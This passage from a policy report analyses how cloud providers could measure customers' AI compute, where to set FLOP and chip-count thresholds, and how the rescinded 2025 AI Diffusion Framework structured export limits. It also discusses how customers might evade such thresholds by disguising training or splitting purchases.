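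The researchers made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. A classifier trained on other disguises, but not the one being tested, detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four methods. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, or at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to look for a brief dip in power. The fourth method alternates inference with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of parameters in an existing model. It would be more useful for modifying a downloaded model than for training a frontier model from scratch.

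Disguising training also uses more compute. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, so the same amount of training would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours. A customer who disguised its training to evade a classifier would therefore reach a cumulative boundary sooner, so the two measures work well together.

### Blind spots

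In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole machine and installs its own operating system, so the provider can't rely on readings from inside it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs offer few trustworthy measurements and that a resourceful adversary can modify them. The provider still knows how many machines it has handed over and for how long, and it can measure their power and network traffic from outside.

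Usage is harder to measure in colocation, where the customer puts its own chips in someone else's building and pays for space, electricity and cooling. The building's operator doesn't bill for accelerator-hours and may have little usage data beyond power readings. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

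The rhythm of the power draw may be more revealing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found, drastically varying the amount of work in each training step, hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

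However, other computing with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. Their results suggest that a landlord could detect training, but they don't suggest that it could measure how much compute a tenant used.

Confidential computing encrypts a customer's code and data even while the chips are processing them. The provider can't read either, but it knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues suggest that the same technology could let customers prove facts about their work, such as which dataset they used, without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in everyday commercial use.

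With managed services, a customer may pay for each training job or each million tokens, while the provider decides which chips to use. The provider knows the total chip-hours, but if several customers share the chips, it needs a rule for dividing those hours among them.

Billing records can overstate how much compute a customer uses when it reserves chips. If a company reserves 1,000 H100s for a year, it is billed for about 8.8 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilisation, that would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips sat idle for half the year, the true figure would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below 10^25. A provider could subtract the idle time, but it would need reliable usage data from the machines. It is simpler to count every reserved hour and let the customer explain any idle time.

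Accelerator counts also leave out work on CPUs. In 2026, Anthropic signed a seven-year, $11.6 billion contract with the cloud company Akamai to support its growing CPU workloads, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*. That is about $1.7 billion a year, enough to rent about 69,000 H100s around the clock at the October 2026 transaction price. If all of the work runs on CPUs, the contract adds nothing to Anthropic's accelerator-hours.

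Heim and Egan left out cloud use without AI chips because in 2023 they saw little risk that anyone would use it to develop dangerous models. CPUs are still a poor substitute for AI chips in training. But an AI company may use them to prepare data, or to run the software that its models use while learning to act as agents. Measuring only the use of AI chips could therefore miss a growing part of model development. Counting CPU operations wouldn't help much, because CPUs do far less arithmetic per dollar. The provider would be more likely to notice such a customer from its spending.

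### What an auditor could check today

An auditor can check accelerator-hours without seeing any customer's code. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million accelerator-hours available in 30 days. If the provider billed customers for 5 million, it has to account for the other 2.2 million as idle time, repairs or its own use. This check is particularly useful for auditing the large cloud companies that also train models, since they may not bill themselves for that training. An auditor can also check capacity by comparing contracts with the number and type of chips installed.

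An auditor has no comparable way to check how many FLOP a customer actually performed. The auditor would need trustworthy readings from the chips or the customer's own training logs. The logs can be unwieldy, because in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs a component fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for a whole cluster.

A government could still set a boundary in FLOP if it fixed the utilisation and number format that every provider must assume. An auditor could check the result, but the provider would in effect be counting accelerator-hours, adjusted for the speed of each chip. A customer training with 16-bit numbers on H100s would reach a boundary of 10^25 FLOP after about 7 million hours if the assumed utilisation were 40%, and after 2.8 million if it were 100%. Assuming 100% would ensure that no such customer could perform more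 than 10^25 operations without crossing the boundary.

It is harder to audit whether a customer used its compute hours for training, because the best classifiers have not yet been shown to work on a large commercial cluster. Their results justify asking a customer what it is doing, but not cutting it off.

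## Where the boundaries could lie and how many customers would cross them

Even with a reliable count of accelerator-hours, a government has to decide how many should trigger closer checks. It could base the threshold on a dangerous capability, the size of the largest training runs, the number of customers it can examine, or what customers spend. Most thresholds governments have used so far come from rules about single models or clusters of chips. They work quite differently when a provider applies them to everything a customer runs in a year.

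### Four ways to choose a level

A government could base a boundary on capability by finding out how much compute it takes to train a model that can do something dangerous, and starting closer checks somewhat below that amount. This would tie the checks directly to the harm. Executive Order 14110 came close to this when it set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, compared with its general threshold of 10^26 (Federal Register, 2023).

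Nobody knows the right level until someone has trained a dangerous model and tested it, and the level then keeps falling as training becomes more efficient. A cloud provider also can't normally see what data a customer uses, so it would have to apply the biology level of 10^23 operations to everyone. That much compute costs only about $190,000 on rented H100s.

A boundary can instead follow the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 new qualifying models a year between 2025 and 2028, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. The number stays fairly steady because the boundary rises as the largest training runs grow, and a steady number helps a regulator plan its staffing.

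But one run can move such a boundary a long way. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known model before February 2025, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that xAI's Grok-3, released that month, took 4.6 × 10^26. The boundary would have jumped ninefold, from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) would have become exempt though it was no safer. Developers also tend to keep the size of their runs secret, so the regulator might not know where the boundary was.

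A government short of staff could decide how many customers to examine and choose those that use the most compute, say the top hundred. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly defines "frontier" models as those in the top 10 by training compute when they came out. This would make the government's workload predictable, but a customer couldn't tell in advance whether it would be in the top hundred, because that depends on how much everyone else rents. The government could avoid this problem by announcing a fixed compute threshold each year, based on the previous year's figures. It would still have no reason to think that the hundredth customer was more dangerous than the hundred-and-first.

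Spending is the easiest of the four for a provider to measure. It also includes work on ordinary processors, which a count of accelerator-hours leaves out. Egan and Heim wanted the burden to fall only on companies that could absorb it, and mentioned an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. However, H100 prices vary more than twofold, so customers with large discounts, presumably the largest customers, could do much more computing before reaching the boundary.

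### The levels in law and what they amount to

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for a single model. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table converts these thresholds into H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Level | Source | H100-hours | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s rented all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations (biological data) | Executive Order 14110 | 70,000 | 33 | 8 |
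| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | 7 million | 3,300 | 800 |
| 10^26 operations | Executive Order 14110 | 70 million | 33,000 | 8,000 |

The order also set a level for clusters, 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that speed would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the two levels are reasonably consistent. Like California's SB 1047, which used the same figure, the order did not specify the bit length. A customer would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the level at 16 bits, but only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B300s at 8 bits, or 7,100 if their 4-bit speed also counts. A cluster level in raw operations therefore gets stricter as chips improve.

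For cloud providers, the order combined the two levels. Until the Commerce Secretary wrote another test, a foreign customer's training run counted as large only if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second in one data centre. A customer using 33,000 H100s for 90 days would have met the first condition but not the second, so customers could have avoided the report by training over three months instead of one.

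Customers would reach all these levels much more easily if a provider counted their total use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the estimate, had 615,000 and would need less than five days. Egan and Heim's suggestion that total use is two to four times a training run may hold for one project, but it is far too low for a leading developer's use over a year. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, and Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments, not final training runs.

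### What the public counts can tell us

No public source breaks down the number of cloud customers by how much compute they use. The nearest official figure comes from a reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to tell BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about security, safety tests and who held the model's weights. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds. It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

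This estimate at least counts companies instead of models. BIS had sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, before it made the estimate, so it had better information than outsiders. But the estimate included companies that own their clusters, which overstates the number of cloud customers, and left out foreign customers, which understates it. It is also more than two years old, and the president has since revoked the order behind the proposal.

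Epoch AI's more detailed list contains 33 models, released up to about mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. They come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. Counting each model as a separate customer would therefore give nearly three times the right number, even before removing developers such as Google that train on their own chips. But the list leaves out unannounced models, and Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models also reached 10^25 FLOP. Where developers published too little information, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores. Those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models whose compute was known.

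Kumar and Manning forecast a steep rise from there, with a median of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, 24 of them above 10^26. For the end of 2028, their median is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. They take the total compute likely to go into training, divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and count how many exceed each level. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell inside its 90% intervals, though some only just did.

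Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got a similar median, about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both estimates may be too high at that threshold, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. At lower thresholds, both are probably too low, because they draw on a database of "notable" models, and in 2025 only 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP qualified as notable.

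The past counts also give some evidence against Egan and Heim's prediction that hardly any customers would be near a boundary at the frontier. Kumar and Manning's figures imply that in 2023 developers released 4 notable models above 10^25 FLOP, 7 between 10^24 and 10^25, and 14 between 10^23 and 10^24. The count roughly doubles with each step down, with no gap between the ranges, and it would rise faster if the database included more small models. These figures count models rather than customers, but they are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the exact position of a boundary matters more than Egan and Heim expected.

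### A ceiling from one company's accounts

Cloud companies' financial accounts allow a rough check, because a customer can't use more compute than it pays for. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out accelerators, reports revenue of $5.1 billion in its *2025 Annual Report*. Microsoft accounted for 67% of that, and no other customer accounted for as much as 10%. The other customers therefore paid about $1.7 billion together. Since 10^26 operations cost about $190 million, at most eight of them could have bought that much. By the same calculation, at most about 87 could have bought 10^25 operations, and about 870 could have bought 10^24.

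The real numbers were probably much lower, because the ceiling assumes that every customer spent exactly the boundary amount. It also assumes they rented H100s at $2.74 an hour. Customers on newer chips may have got more computing for their money, which would raise the ceiling.

The maximum number of CoreWeave customers that could reach 10^26 changes quickly. In 2024, according to Fortune (2025), the company had revenue of $1.92 billion, with 62% from Microsoft and 15% from a second company. The rest could have come from at most two more customers at 10^26, for a total of four, compared with nine in 2025. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of as much as $13.3 billion for 2026. That could come from 69 such customers if they all spent the minimum, but from far fewer if a handful still provide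 most of the revenue.

Revenue figures can also misrepresent how much compute each user has. Microsoft may use some of the compute it rents from CoreWeave to serve other companies, so one CoreWeave customer could represent several users. A customer that divides its spending among five providers might look small to each of them.

The same report helps to set a minimum for the number of customers. Meta has agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion through 2031, and OpenAI up to $6.5 billion. Each contract is worth more than $1 billion a year if used in full. Microsoft spent more than that in 2025, and Anthropic rents nearly all of its roughly one million H100-equivalents. So at least four customers probably rent enough compute for 10^26 operations a year.

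### A worked estimate for 2026

The answer depends heavily on whether the boundary applies to a customer's largest training run or to its total use over a year, so it is worth estimating both. For the largest run, the assumptions are:

- Developers release 32 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, of which 17 are above 10^26. These are the differences between Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026.
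- Two to three times as many models are above 10^24 as above 10^25, roughly the pattern of 2023. The upper figure is then doubled, because the database misses many smaller models. This gives 64 to 192.
- Each developer releases between 1.5 and 3 of these models in the year.
- Between 40% and 80% of the developers rent their chips. Two of the five largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly everything, and smaller developers probably rent more often.

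For total use over a year, the estimate starts from the supply of chips:

- Customers other than the five largest developers rent between 1 and 4 million H100-equivalents. The five had about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, which was probably less than half of the world's AI compute. Owners use much of the remainder themselves.
- None of these customers rents more than 80,000 chips. Those renting 8,000 to 80,000 average 20,000, those renting 800 to 8,000 average 2,000, and those renting 80 to 800 average 200.
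- The chips are either evenly spread, with a quarter going to each of these groups and a quarter to smaller customers, or concentrated at the top, with shares of 90%, 9% and 0.9%. The concentrated version copies the way Kumar and Manning found training compute divided among models in 2023.

If 1 million chips are spread evenly, 250,000 go to customers who average 20,000 each, so about 13 customers cross the 10^26 threshold. If 4 million chips are concentrated among the largest customers, 180 customers cross it.

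| Boundary | Yearly rental cost | Customers whose largest run crosses it | Customers whose total use crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.9 million | 9 to 100 | 140 to 5,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | 4 to 17 | 90 to 550 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | 2 to 9 | 13 to 180 |

The last column leaves out the five largest developers, at least three of which rent compute. The ranges come from a handful of guesses, and the true numbers could lie outside them. The low figure for 10^24 is especially doubtful because it relies on a pattern among notable models, and that pattern would miss small customers.

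The difference between the last two columns is probably more reliable than the numbers in them. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect a small number of customers, and at 10^26 FLOP it would, if a provider could single out the largest run. But providers can measure total use much more easily, and on that measure a boundary of 10^26 FLOP a year might catch dozens of companies or more, many of them just running a popular product. To catch only a handful, the government would have to raise the boundary to around 10^27 FLOP, or $1.9 billion, a year. A boundary that high would miss a company that rented 33,000 H100s for 90 days, trained one model with 10^26 FLOP and did nothing else.

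A government could avoid this problem by combining a yearly total with a limit on how many chips are linked at any one time. The product company might spread its 8,000 chips over many regions to be near its users, whereas the covert developer needs its 33,000 in one place. The US remote access rule already uses a similar capacity limit, although at 12 million TPP it is far lower.

### Figures that providers could supply

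Providers could replace most of these guesses with figures from their billing records, and wouldn't need to name any customer. A useful return would cover twelve months and contain:

- the number of customers in each band of accelerator-hours, separately for each type of chip
- the largest number of linked chips that customers in each band used at once
- the number of customers between half and twice each proposed boundary
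- the provider's own use, separate from what it rents out
- the share of each band that goes to resellers.

The number of customers near each boundary would show whether there is a gap between heavy and light users, and so how precisely a government has to set the boundary. Some customers use more than one provider, so adding up the providers' returns would give totals that are too high unless providers could identify the customers they share.

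None of this looks difficult. CoreWeave already tells shareholders that its number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million grew about 150% in 2025, though its shareholder letter doesn't give the number. BIS could probably demand such figures without a new law. Its 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information for studies of industries that support national defence, and the end of Executive Order 14110 did not repeal that Act.

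### Keeping a boundary up to date

Any level of compute a government chooses as the boundary will soon be wrong. Kumar and Manning found that the number of models above any fixed level grows by more each year than the year before. But a government that raises the boundary to keep the number down lets through models that it would have examined a year earlier. Whatever procedure it uses to revise the boundary, it has to decide whether the growing number of models or the unexamined ones worry it more.

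Most existing rules leave revision to an agency's discretion. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Secretary to update the levels "as needed on a regular basis", and the EU's AI Office can move its threshold up or down. An agency with this power can respond to something unexpected, such as a small model with an alarming ability, but it can also leave the levels unchanged. In September 2024, BIS proposed keeping both numbers from the order and changing only details, such as raising the network speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Customers signing a three-year contract would not know which rules would apply by its end.

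A schedule solves that problem. If the boundary rose fourfold every January, for example, everyone could plan for it. But whoever sets the schedule has to guess the growth rate, and estimates differ widely. Kumar and Manning had one source implying that compute for AI grows 3.4-fold a year and another implying 6.3-fold. After three years of fourfold increases, the boundary would be 64 times its starting level. That would be somewhat too high if compute had grown 39-fold, as the lower estimate implies, and about four times too low if it had grown 250-fold, as the higher one implies.

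Indexing replaces the guess with a measurement. Tying the boundary to the single largest run would repeat the Grok-3 problem, but a regulator could use the average of the ten largest runs, or limit how far the boundary can move in a year. For customer checks, an index based on providers' returns makes more sense, because the regulator could audit those and would not depend on developers to disclose their runs. The regulator might set each year's boundary at the level that 100 customers had crossed the year before.

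If such an index runs on its own, the boundary doubles when the whole industry doubles its compute, even if every customer just below it can now train something dangerous. The index therefore needs a ceiling, set at a level of compute that the government considers risky however many customers reach it, and an agency that can lower the ceiling between annual revisions. Once the ceiling keeps the boundary lower than the index would set it, the number of customers to check will grow, and the government will have to pay for more staff or make the checks lighter.

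## Chip-quantity tiers in the 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set how many advanced chips a foreign company could buy before it faced closer scrutiny. It is the only schedule of compute limits the United States has published for several years ahead, and the most detailed volume-based screening scheme yet written into US rules, but BIS never enforced it. The agency announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, and formally removed it in November 2026 as part of the remote access rule.

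The framework mostly concerned chips that companies buy rather than rent. BIS required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the quantity. It treated countries in three groups, which commentators called tiers. Tier 1 was 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies could generally buy without a licence. BIS kept its existing restrictions on Tier 3, which was China and the other countries under US arms embargoes. Quantity mattered most in Tier 2, which was the remaining countries, including India, Brazil and Poland.

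According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule was meant to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Companies there could still get more chips if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict conditions.

### From a signed statement to approval of the company

BIS gave its limits only in TPP. The table converts them at 15,824 TPP for each H100.

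| Computing power in a Tier 2 country | In H100s | What BIS required |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer | 1,700 | A signed statement from the buyer |
| More than that, until the country reached 790 million TPP | 50,000 for the whole country | A licence for the export |
| 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Approval of the company as a "national validated end user" |
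| Up to 7% of a company's total AI computing power | No fixed number | Approval of the company as a "universal validated end user" |

The low-volume exception let small buyers avoid a licence. The buyer signed a statement that it had not already received its annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP under the exception, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A buyer had to report using up its allowance. BIS counted the total that the buyer's ultimate parent received from all sellers, so a company couldn't get a bigger allowance by using several suppliers or subsidiaries.

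BIS described the annual allowance of 1,700 H100s as well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. At 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than six months for 10^25. The allowance reset every January, so a company could buy 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. Together, these could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

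The buyer's statement also had a gap. BIS said buyers would certify that the new order wouldn't take them over the limit, but the model wording in the regulation left this out. A company that had already received 1,600 H100s that year could truthfully sign the statement while ordering 1,600 more. The second order would still have broken the rule, but the statement alone would not have revealed it.

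For purchases above the low-volume exception's limit, the seller applied for a licence and attached a purchase order or similar contract. BIS would normally approve applications until the chips it had licensed for that country reached 790 million TPP, and then refuse the rest. This allocation covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS could double it for a government that promised to protect the chips. Purchases under the exception did not count towards it.

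A company that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user. BIS examined each applicant and let those it approved receive chips without a licence for each order. National status covered only one country, so a company needed separate approval for each additional country. The limit on chips under this status rose each quarter until 2027, and BIS set it to allow clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips that validated end users received did not count towards the country's allocation.

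Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies and partners. A single approval let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. These percentages would let a company keep expanding abroad as long as it also expanded at home, whereas a fixed limit would eventually stop it.

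### Conditions for larger volumes

A validated end user had to accept conditions that went far beyond proving its identity. They included the following:

- remove any foreign control or influence linked to the embargoed countries, and report ownership stakes and debts connected with them
- protect its data centres to a demanding US federal security standard, with an outside assessor confirming this every year
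- vet people with unescorted access to the data centre
- log how customers and staff used its systems
- report its chips to BIS twice a year, keep records for five years and allow on-site reviews.

Stakes in some listed companies were exempt from reporting if they were below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. BIS added together the stakes of investors who were affiliated or acting in concert, which could catch groups of small investors whom the banks' 25% test would miss.

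National applicants also had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it, and explain how they would show that the chips were still in the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

The amount of compute therefore determined when BIS would examine a company, but the examination mostly covered ownership, security and use. Egan and Heim's scheme has a similar structure, but the framework also let BIS refuse to approve a company or later withdraw its approval.

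### Provisions for cloud providers

Two smaller provisions dealt with cloud customers directly. A company in an allied country that bought chips without a licence had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside the allied group for training certain advanced models, unless BIS agreed. The restriction covered models with unpublished weights trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those no more capable than the best model with published weights. The seller had to send this promise to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s.

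BIS also added a warning sign to its guidance for US cloud companies. It applied when a provider helped train such a model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the allied group. Under the guidance, the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

This was close to a volume-based customer check combined with a test of where the customer was headquartered, but it consisted of little more than one question. It also depended on the provider knowing what the customer was training and how many operations the training used, which billing records don't show. Approved companies could still rent out chips for running finished models.

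### Objections to the limits

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a trade group representing almost the entire US chip industry by revenue, called for a major rethink. It considered the 26.9 million TPP limit already out of date because the TPP of some members' products had increased almost fourfold in two years. Under the limit, a buyer could get 1,700 Nvidia H100s but only about 480 B300s.

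To some extent, a limit in TPP should work this way, because a buyer needs fewer chips if each one is faster. The association's better point was that ordinary data centres are also growing. BIS let the limit for national validated end users rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but kept the low-volume exception fixed. If the exception had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 215 million TPP by 2027.

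The association objected more strongly to the country allocations. India and Luxembourg would have received the same amount. One large cloud company could have used up a country's entire allocation, and companies would have had a reason to apply early and ask for too much, partly to block competitors. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* adds that if companies applied before their plans were firm, BIS's running total for each country would include chips that nobody ended up buying. BIS also hadn't explained how it would choose between applicants if the remaining allocation couldn't cover them all.

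Some of the association's complaints about counting were less convincing. It gave an example in which chips with 0.9 million TPP passed through several countries during manufacture and added 2.7 million TPP to those countries' combined totals. But BIS had exempted many manufacturing shipments from the totals, so this would presumably have happened only when a shipment didn't qualify for the exemption. The association also complained that the allocations didn't allow for replacing failed chips. BIS did plan to stop counting failed chips, although it didn't explain how it would learn about them from buyers who weren't validated end users.

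BIS limited the low-volume exception to direct sales, so that sellers would know who was getting the chips. The association replied that a manufacturer usually knows the final user even when a distributor handles the sale, because the manufacturer has to plan the networking and power supply. That is plausible for a large data centre, but less so for someone buying a few dozen chips.

### Many small buyers

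A more serious weakness of the exception was that buyers could work together. CSIS pointed out that a company at its limit could get another company to buy chips for it, and that the seller would usually not see what happened to the chips afterwards. BIS barred buyers from using the exception to pass chips to someone else in the same country, but it relied heavily on buyers' own statements to track the totals.

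Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the framework but asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip limit. Anthropic estimated that an order of that size was worth about $40 million. Its post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned that smugglers could make several purchases just below the limit. Because BIS added up all the chips each parent company received in a year, this would work only if the buyers appeared to be unrelated. The concern was realistic given Anthropic's report that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in other countries.

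Twenty apparently unrelated companies could have bought 34,000 H100s between them in a year, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Thirty could have bought 51,000, more than a whole country's allocation, and none of those chips would have counted towards it. The exception generally limited how many chips each owner could receive, so it might not have stopped all twenty companies from placing theirs in the same data centre. The limit in the remote access rule applies to each data centre, which makes this kind of splitting harder.

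Fortune (2025) reported in February that some officials in the new Trump administration also wanted a lower limit. By April they were considering a limit of 500 H100s, according to a single source in InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*. The Express Tribune also attributes the figure to one source, probably the same one, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

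Under a limit of 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP), someone assembling 33,000 chips would have needed 66 companies instead of 20, which would have cost more and created more chances of discovery. But BIS would also have had to review every honest buyer who wanted between 500 and 1,700 chips. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and did not suggest a number. A lower limit would not have helped BIS recognise that the 66 companies had the same owner.

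### Rescission without enforcement

Officials also discussed replacing the country groups with agreements between governments. Wilbur Ross, a former Commerce Secretary, said the idea was "still a work in progress", according to The Express Tribune.

BIS abandoned the framework shortly before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that AI and chip companies thought the framework was too complex and would make it difficult to sell abroad. The administration was then working on a replacement, but by July, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reported that there might not be one. The remote access rule has no general system of chip allocations for the rest of the world.

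BIS never enforced the framework, so the rule provides evidence about design and political acceptance, but not about whether companies would have complied or whether the limits would have kept large clusters away from the people BIS was worried about. Anthropic claimed that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before the framework took effect, but its figures concern chipmaking equipment and Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, which were both subject to other controls.

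The framework's rescission is hard to interpret even as evidence about political acceptance. The chip industry objected to nearly every part of the framework, while Anthropic and some officials wanted a stricter limit on small orders. A new administration was also deciding whether to keep its predecessor's rule. The rescission therefore shows that this combination of global licensing, country groups and allocations lacked support in 2025. It is much weaker evidence of whether cloud companies or Congress would accept closer checks on a few large customers.

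### What carries over to rented chips

Cloud providers could adopt the framework's single unit of measurement, total processing performance (TPP). They could then add up a customer's H100s and B300s without setting a separate threshold for each chip model, although the B300's 4-bit speed distorts the comparison between them.

Annual counting could also apply to cloud customers, but providers would have to include the length of the rental. A company that buys 1,700 H100s keeps them, so BIS could count the chips once, on delivery. A cloud customer might rent the same number for only a month. A year's rental would come to about 14.9 million accelerator-hours, enough for roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cost about $41 million at the October 2026 transaction price, close to Anthropic's figure for buying the chips outright.

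Giving customers more access in return for more assurance could be especially useful. A large customer could go through one thorough check of its owners and intended use, then order more compute up to an agreed level without a new check each time. This would suit AI developers whose needs grow quickly. The provider would still have to watch for changes of ownership, and it would handle building security itself because the customer doesn't control the guards or server rooms.

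National allocations don't obviously fit customer checks. The number of chips other Indian companies have rented, for example, doesn't affect whether a particular Indian company needs closer scrutiny. A shared limit would also encourage customers to reserve compute early and keep rivals out, as the chip industry feared would happen with chip purchases.

Cloud companies don't need to rely as heavily on signed statements, because they can meter each customer's use themselves. However, each provider can see only its own records.

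## Adding up use across accounts, affiliates and providers

Before comparing a customer's compute use with a boundary, a provider has to decide how far back to count and which accounts belong to the same customer. If it chooses badly, a developer can use nearly twice the boundary without lying.

### Calendar, rolling and project windows

Suppose the boundary is one million accelerator-hours a quarter, and a developer rents 1,250 H100s from 2 March to 30 April. The run uses 1.8 million accelerator-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the provider starts a new count each calendar quarter, it records 900,000 hours in the first quarter and 900,000 in the second. The developer can therefore stay below the boundary in both quarters by timing the run to span them.

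With a rolling window, the provider adds up use over the previous 90 days, and repeats this every day. The same developer crosses the boundary on 4 April, the 34th day of training, with nearly four weeks left.

A developer can get around a rolling window too. It could train for 30 days, stop for 60 and then train for another 30, so the run would take 120 days instead of 60. Each new day of training replaces one that has just dropped out of the window, so the total never exceeds 900,000 hours. The developer also has to give up its chips during the break, because a provider that counts reserved hours would include the hours when the chips sat idle.

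A third option is to count all the hours a customer spends on one project, however long it lasts. The table shows when each method would catch each of three customers.

| H100s rented | Calendar quarter | Rolling 90 days | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 for 60 days, half on each side of a quarter's end | never | day 34 | day 34 |
| 1,250 for 30 days, a 60-day break, then 30 more days | never | never | day 94 |
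| 450 for a year | never | never | day 93 |

Counting by project catches all three, but a provider can't easily tell where one project ends and the next begins. A customer could present the second half of a training run as a new project. Some projects also run indefinitely, so a company running a chatbot on 50 H100s would cross the boundary after a little over two years. The provider could ask whether a new order continues earlier work, but it would mostly have to believe the answer.

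A rolling window is easier to automate, and a second, longer one would catch customers who build up a large total slowly. The customer with 450 H100s uses 3.9 million GPU-hours in a year, more than twice as many as the developer in the first row. If the provider also set a boundary of two million GPU-hours over 365 days, this customer would cross it on day 186.

Older rules in tax and banking add up amounts over periods of different lengths. A British business has to register for value-added tax (VAT) once its taxable turnover over the previous 12 months passes £90,000, regardless of when its financial year ends. US banks add up a customer's cash deposits over a single business day when deciding whether to report them. A day is far too short for compute, since a training run can last for months.

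### Which companies count as one customer

The simplest method is to count each account separately, but anyone can defeat that by opening another account. Adding up all the accounts of one legal entity is only slightly harder. Honest companies often want this anyway, because their combined use can earn volume discounts. AWS, for example, lets a company put several accounts on one bill and combines their use when calculating discounts.

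Use is harder to add up across affiliates. Suppose five companies each rent 200 H100s, or 3.2 million TPP. If one investor owns all five outright, their use would be combined under any reasonable ownership test. The total would be 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, which is above the 12 million TPP in the US remote access rule.

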